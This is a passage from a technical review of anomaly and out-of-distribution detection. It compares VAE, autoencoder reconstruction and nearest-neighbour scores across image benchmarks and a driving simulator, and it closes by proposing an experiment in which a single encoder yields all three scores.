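AUROC varies far less between networks than between datasets. The VAE's clearest gain was on the digit 7, where its AUROC was 0.997 and the plain autoencoder's was 0.966. On photographs, the plain autoencoder was best for seven of the nine classes, though often by less than 0.01. Training a network as a VAE therefore makes little difference to detection by itself if the score is still reconstruction error. The experiment does not test the likelihood or the KL term as scores.

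The excellent results on MNIST depend heavily on the choice of normal class. A network trained only on 1s, which are single strokes, reconstructs a 0 or an 8 poorly, which makes those digits easier to detect. An and Cho also trained an autoencoder and a VAE on the other digits and tested them on detecting 1s, and both had AUROCs below 0.14. Schneider and colleagues tested only the easier case, with 1 as the normal class.

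On CIFAR-10, the networks seem to have relied mainly on colour. Their reconstructions were blurred, and a red truck was reconstructed in the colours of dog photographs. Trucks and cars were therefore easiest to tell from dogs, with AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.77 for the plain autoencoder. Birds, cats and deer, whose colours are closer to those of dogs, had AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.55. A more exact likelihood over the same pixels would not obviously separate these animals from dogs any better, but features that represent ears and snouts might.

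### Photographs of manufactured parts

Nearest-neighbour methods have had their best-known success in industrial inspection. Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a benchmark of images of manufactured products, and report AUROCs of up to 99.6% for telling defective products from intact ones. PatchCore differs from an ordinary autoencoder in three ways. Its features come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to learn from the pixels of a couple of hundred intact products. It also scores small patches separately and uses the distance to stored examples. The result therefore doesn't show that neighbour distance by itself beats reconstruction error on such images.

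The features account for part of the advantage. *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* tests several detectors on raw images and on vectors from pretrained networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VisA, another collection of industrial product images. Nearest neighbours and two diffusion-based detectors, one of which scores inputs by reconstruction, did better on the vectors. Each detector used the same scoring method on both, so the gain must come from the change in representation. Networks pretrained without labels generally produced better vectors than classifiers did, and networks adapted to the target images produced the best.

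The reverse experiment keeps the pretrained features and changes the score. *SubspaceAD* does this for product images with its PCA score, so reconstruction error can be computed from pretrained features instead of pixels. A fair comparison with PatchCore would use a detector of this type with the same pretrained network, patches and training images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier apply this principle to ordinary photographs by computing many scores from each trained classifier. This holds the features fixed, so it isolates the effect of the score better than comparing separately trained detectors. Neither reconstruction-based nor neighbour-based scores performed best on every architecture. The results cannot be compared with the figures above because they rank detectors by measures of failure detection instead of AUROC. They also do not cover the plain versions of the three scores.

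### A simulated car

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their β-VAE detector with other detectors in a driving simulator. Training images covered rain and brightness levels from 0 to 50%. In the test scenes, the rain, the brightness or both rose above that range, or the car drove on an unfamiliar road. The other detectors used either the reconstruction error of a VAE or Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point.

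For each type, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained one detector on variations in rain and another on variations in brightness. A single detector mostly failed when the other condition changed. A pair of them, raising an alarm if either did, performed better. The β-VAE detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.98% over three scenes. (The paper swaps the usual formulas for precision and recall, but F1 is the same either way.)

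Late alarms could explain nearly all of the detector's errors. Conditions change two seconds into a 20-second scene, which leaves about 234 OOD frames, and alarms came 12.6 frames late on average. A detector with that delay and no other errors would have an F1 of about 97%.

On the unfamiliar road, the β-VAE had a precision of 46%, while the competing detectors, including reconstruction error, had about 1%. The test measured whether a detector could rule out rain and brightness as the cause. The competing detectors did raise an alarm, which was correct for plain OOD detection because the road was unfamiliar. This result therefore concerns explanation more than detection.

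The other detectors differed from the β-VAE in much more than the score. The reconstruction VAEs had codes of 1,024 numbers and the usual weight on the KL term, while the β-VAE had a code of 30 numbers and a higher weight. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose both settings using scenes labelled by rain and brightness, and used the same scenes to choose which five of the 30 numbers the detector would use. They set its thresholds based on false alarms in trial runs.

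Their test of the design choices is more informative, because some versions differ only in which latent numbers the detector reads:

| Code length and KL weight | F1, five numbers | F1, all numbers | Lowest sensitivity, five numbers | Lowest sensitivity, all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 1.0 | 95.8% | 85.9% | 63% | 73% |
| 40 and 1.0 | 84.7% | 69.0% | 54% | 42% |
| 30 and 1.2 | 94.9% | 89.7% | 71% | 53% |

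The lowest sensitivity is the smaller of the detector's sensitivities to rain and to brightness. Selecting five numbers raised F1 in every row, but in the top row it made the detector less sensitive to one of the two conditions. The selection used scenes in which only rain and brightness vary, so its benefit may not extend to other conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens.

### One encoder, three scores

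None of these studies computes all three scores from one encoder. *Combining KNN with AutoEncoder for Outlier Detection* includes both plain scores and a combination, but the combined method introduces new codes, a new score and an automatic choice of network structure, and any of these could explain its lead. The combined method also beat an isolation forest and a more robust type of autoencoder. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that researchers should analyse detectors component by component as well as end to end, which would help separate the effects of the three changes.

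The missing experiment is not difficult. Train one VAE on in-distribution data and store the encoder's mean $\mu(x_i)$ for every training input. Each test input $x$ then gets three scores from the same network:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert \mu(x)-\mu_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad s_{\text{rec}}(x)=\frac{1}{D}\lVert x-g(\mu(x))\rVert^2,\qquad s_{\text{VAE}}(x)=-\log \hat p(x).$$

Here $\mu_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored mean, $g$ gives the mean of the decoder's distribution, and $\hat p(x)$ is the importance-weighted estimate of the likelihood. The codes should be put on a common scale before the neighbour search. The values of $k$, the code length and the decoder's variance should be chosen using only in-distribution data, and the results should cover several training runs. Each pair of datasets should be tested in both directions, with each dataset serving once as the in-distribution set, because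 visually simple images tend to get low reconstruction errors and high likelihoods.

This encoder was trained as part of a VAE, whose KL term pulls all codes towards the prior, and this could put neighbour distance at a disadvantage. A second round should therefore start from the frozen features of a pretrained network. Neighbour search would use those features directly, and a single VAE trained on them would supply both the reconstruction error and the likelihood. Comparing scores within a round shows the effect of the score, and a comparison between rounds does the same for the representation.

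*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* already covers most of the second round. It ran nearest neighbours and a VAE on the same pretrained vectors, and getting the VAE's likelihood would require only a different calculation with the trained network.
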